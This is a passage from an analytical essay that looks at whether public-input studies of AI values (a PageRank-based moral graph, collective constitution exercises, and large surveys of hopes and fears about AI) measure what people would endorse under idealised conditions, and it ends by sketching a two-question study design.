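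Next, participants read three stories, also written by GPT-4, about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked values. "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most often among women who had had or considered an abortion, rose in the ranking as more people took part, although nobody had specified whom the system should treat as an expert.

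The process left 89.1 per cent of participants feeling well represented. The researchers also showed participants their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought theirs was fairly placed. The graph contained one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its arrows when they combined the results. They expect cycles where people's interests really are opposed, and suggest that designers then take a vote or build separate models for different people.

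The study doesn't measure Rosati's first tier, because nobody worked out what participants would want for themselves if they were better informed, and the questions concerned advice to other people. The stories are closer to her second tier, because an actual person judges whether a change in someone's values is an improvement. But the person who changes is fictional, and a participant can think that a character has become wiser without caring what she herself would want after the same change. The stories may also have influenced the answers, since the researchers had GPT-4 write them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that more work is needed on how much a convincing story can sway people. The 89 per cent who found their value's position fair were judging the legitimacy of the process.

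Klingefjord and colleagues contrast their approach with CEV, which they think treats people as black boxes. They hope a superintelligent AI could one day add new values and arrows to the graph for people to check. Agnes could then reject a step before the AI acted on it. But people would check one step at a time, and Agnes could approve of every step in a series without caring about where the series led. PageRank relies on the assumption that judgements of wisdom carry over from one arrow to the next. The researchers say this seems to hold for at least one step and needs more study.

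### Public input to AI developers

The moral graph was partly a response to an earlier exercise. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how the company asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot by voting on existing rules or proposing their own. Klingefjord and colleagues object that some proposals, such as that the AI should always do the right thing, were too vague to guide anything. Votes on rules for a chatbot also measure only support for the rules, which is neither of Rosati's tiers.

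OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a more international study. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

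OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the answers suggested and set aside or postponed others. This study measured neither tier. The rankings show which answers people preferred on the day, not what they would want for themselves under C, and nobody asked them whether they would defer to such wishes. The 80 per cent figure is an average rate of agreement between rankings, not the share of people who endorsed the Model Spec. Participants didn't read the whole document, and OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with them and that people need more context and time to deliberate. More time would bring their answers closer to ones given under ordinary optimal conditions, but the questions would still be about the model's behaviour.

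The samples have since grown much larger. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. Forty-eight per cent put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, while 64 per cent feared that people would lose their jobs to it and 56 per cent feared that people would come to depend on it for their thinking. Anthropic found that on most questions Americans did not divide sharply by party, region or education, and that any differences were largely in how strongly they felt. Anthropic also mentions separate interviews with 81,000 Claude users around the world.

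Such a large sample gives a precise estimate of what Americans hope and fear, but hopes and fears belong to neither tier. The fear of dependence comes closest to the second, since people who have it seem to worry about what AI might turn them into. A natural follow-up would be to ask them whether they would care about what they came to want after years of relying on AI. The finding about strength of feeling matters more for CEV than for a simple vote, because Yudkowsky would give strong wishes more weight.

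A developer can also consult people without surveying the public. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic intends its models to have, acknowledges feedback from colleagues and outside reviewers. Good reviewers can improve such a document, but their comments don't show what the people affected by it would endorse.

To measure both tiers, researchers would have to ask the same people two questions and choose a C that they could bring about. They could ask Bernard on a quiet morning whether he cares what he would want for himself after two months of Friday suppers. After he had attended for two months, they could ask whether he wants a particular thing for himself as he was before the first supper. They would have to ask the first question before the suppers began, because the suppers might change whose judgement he trusts. They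 could then count the villagers who said yes both times.
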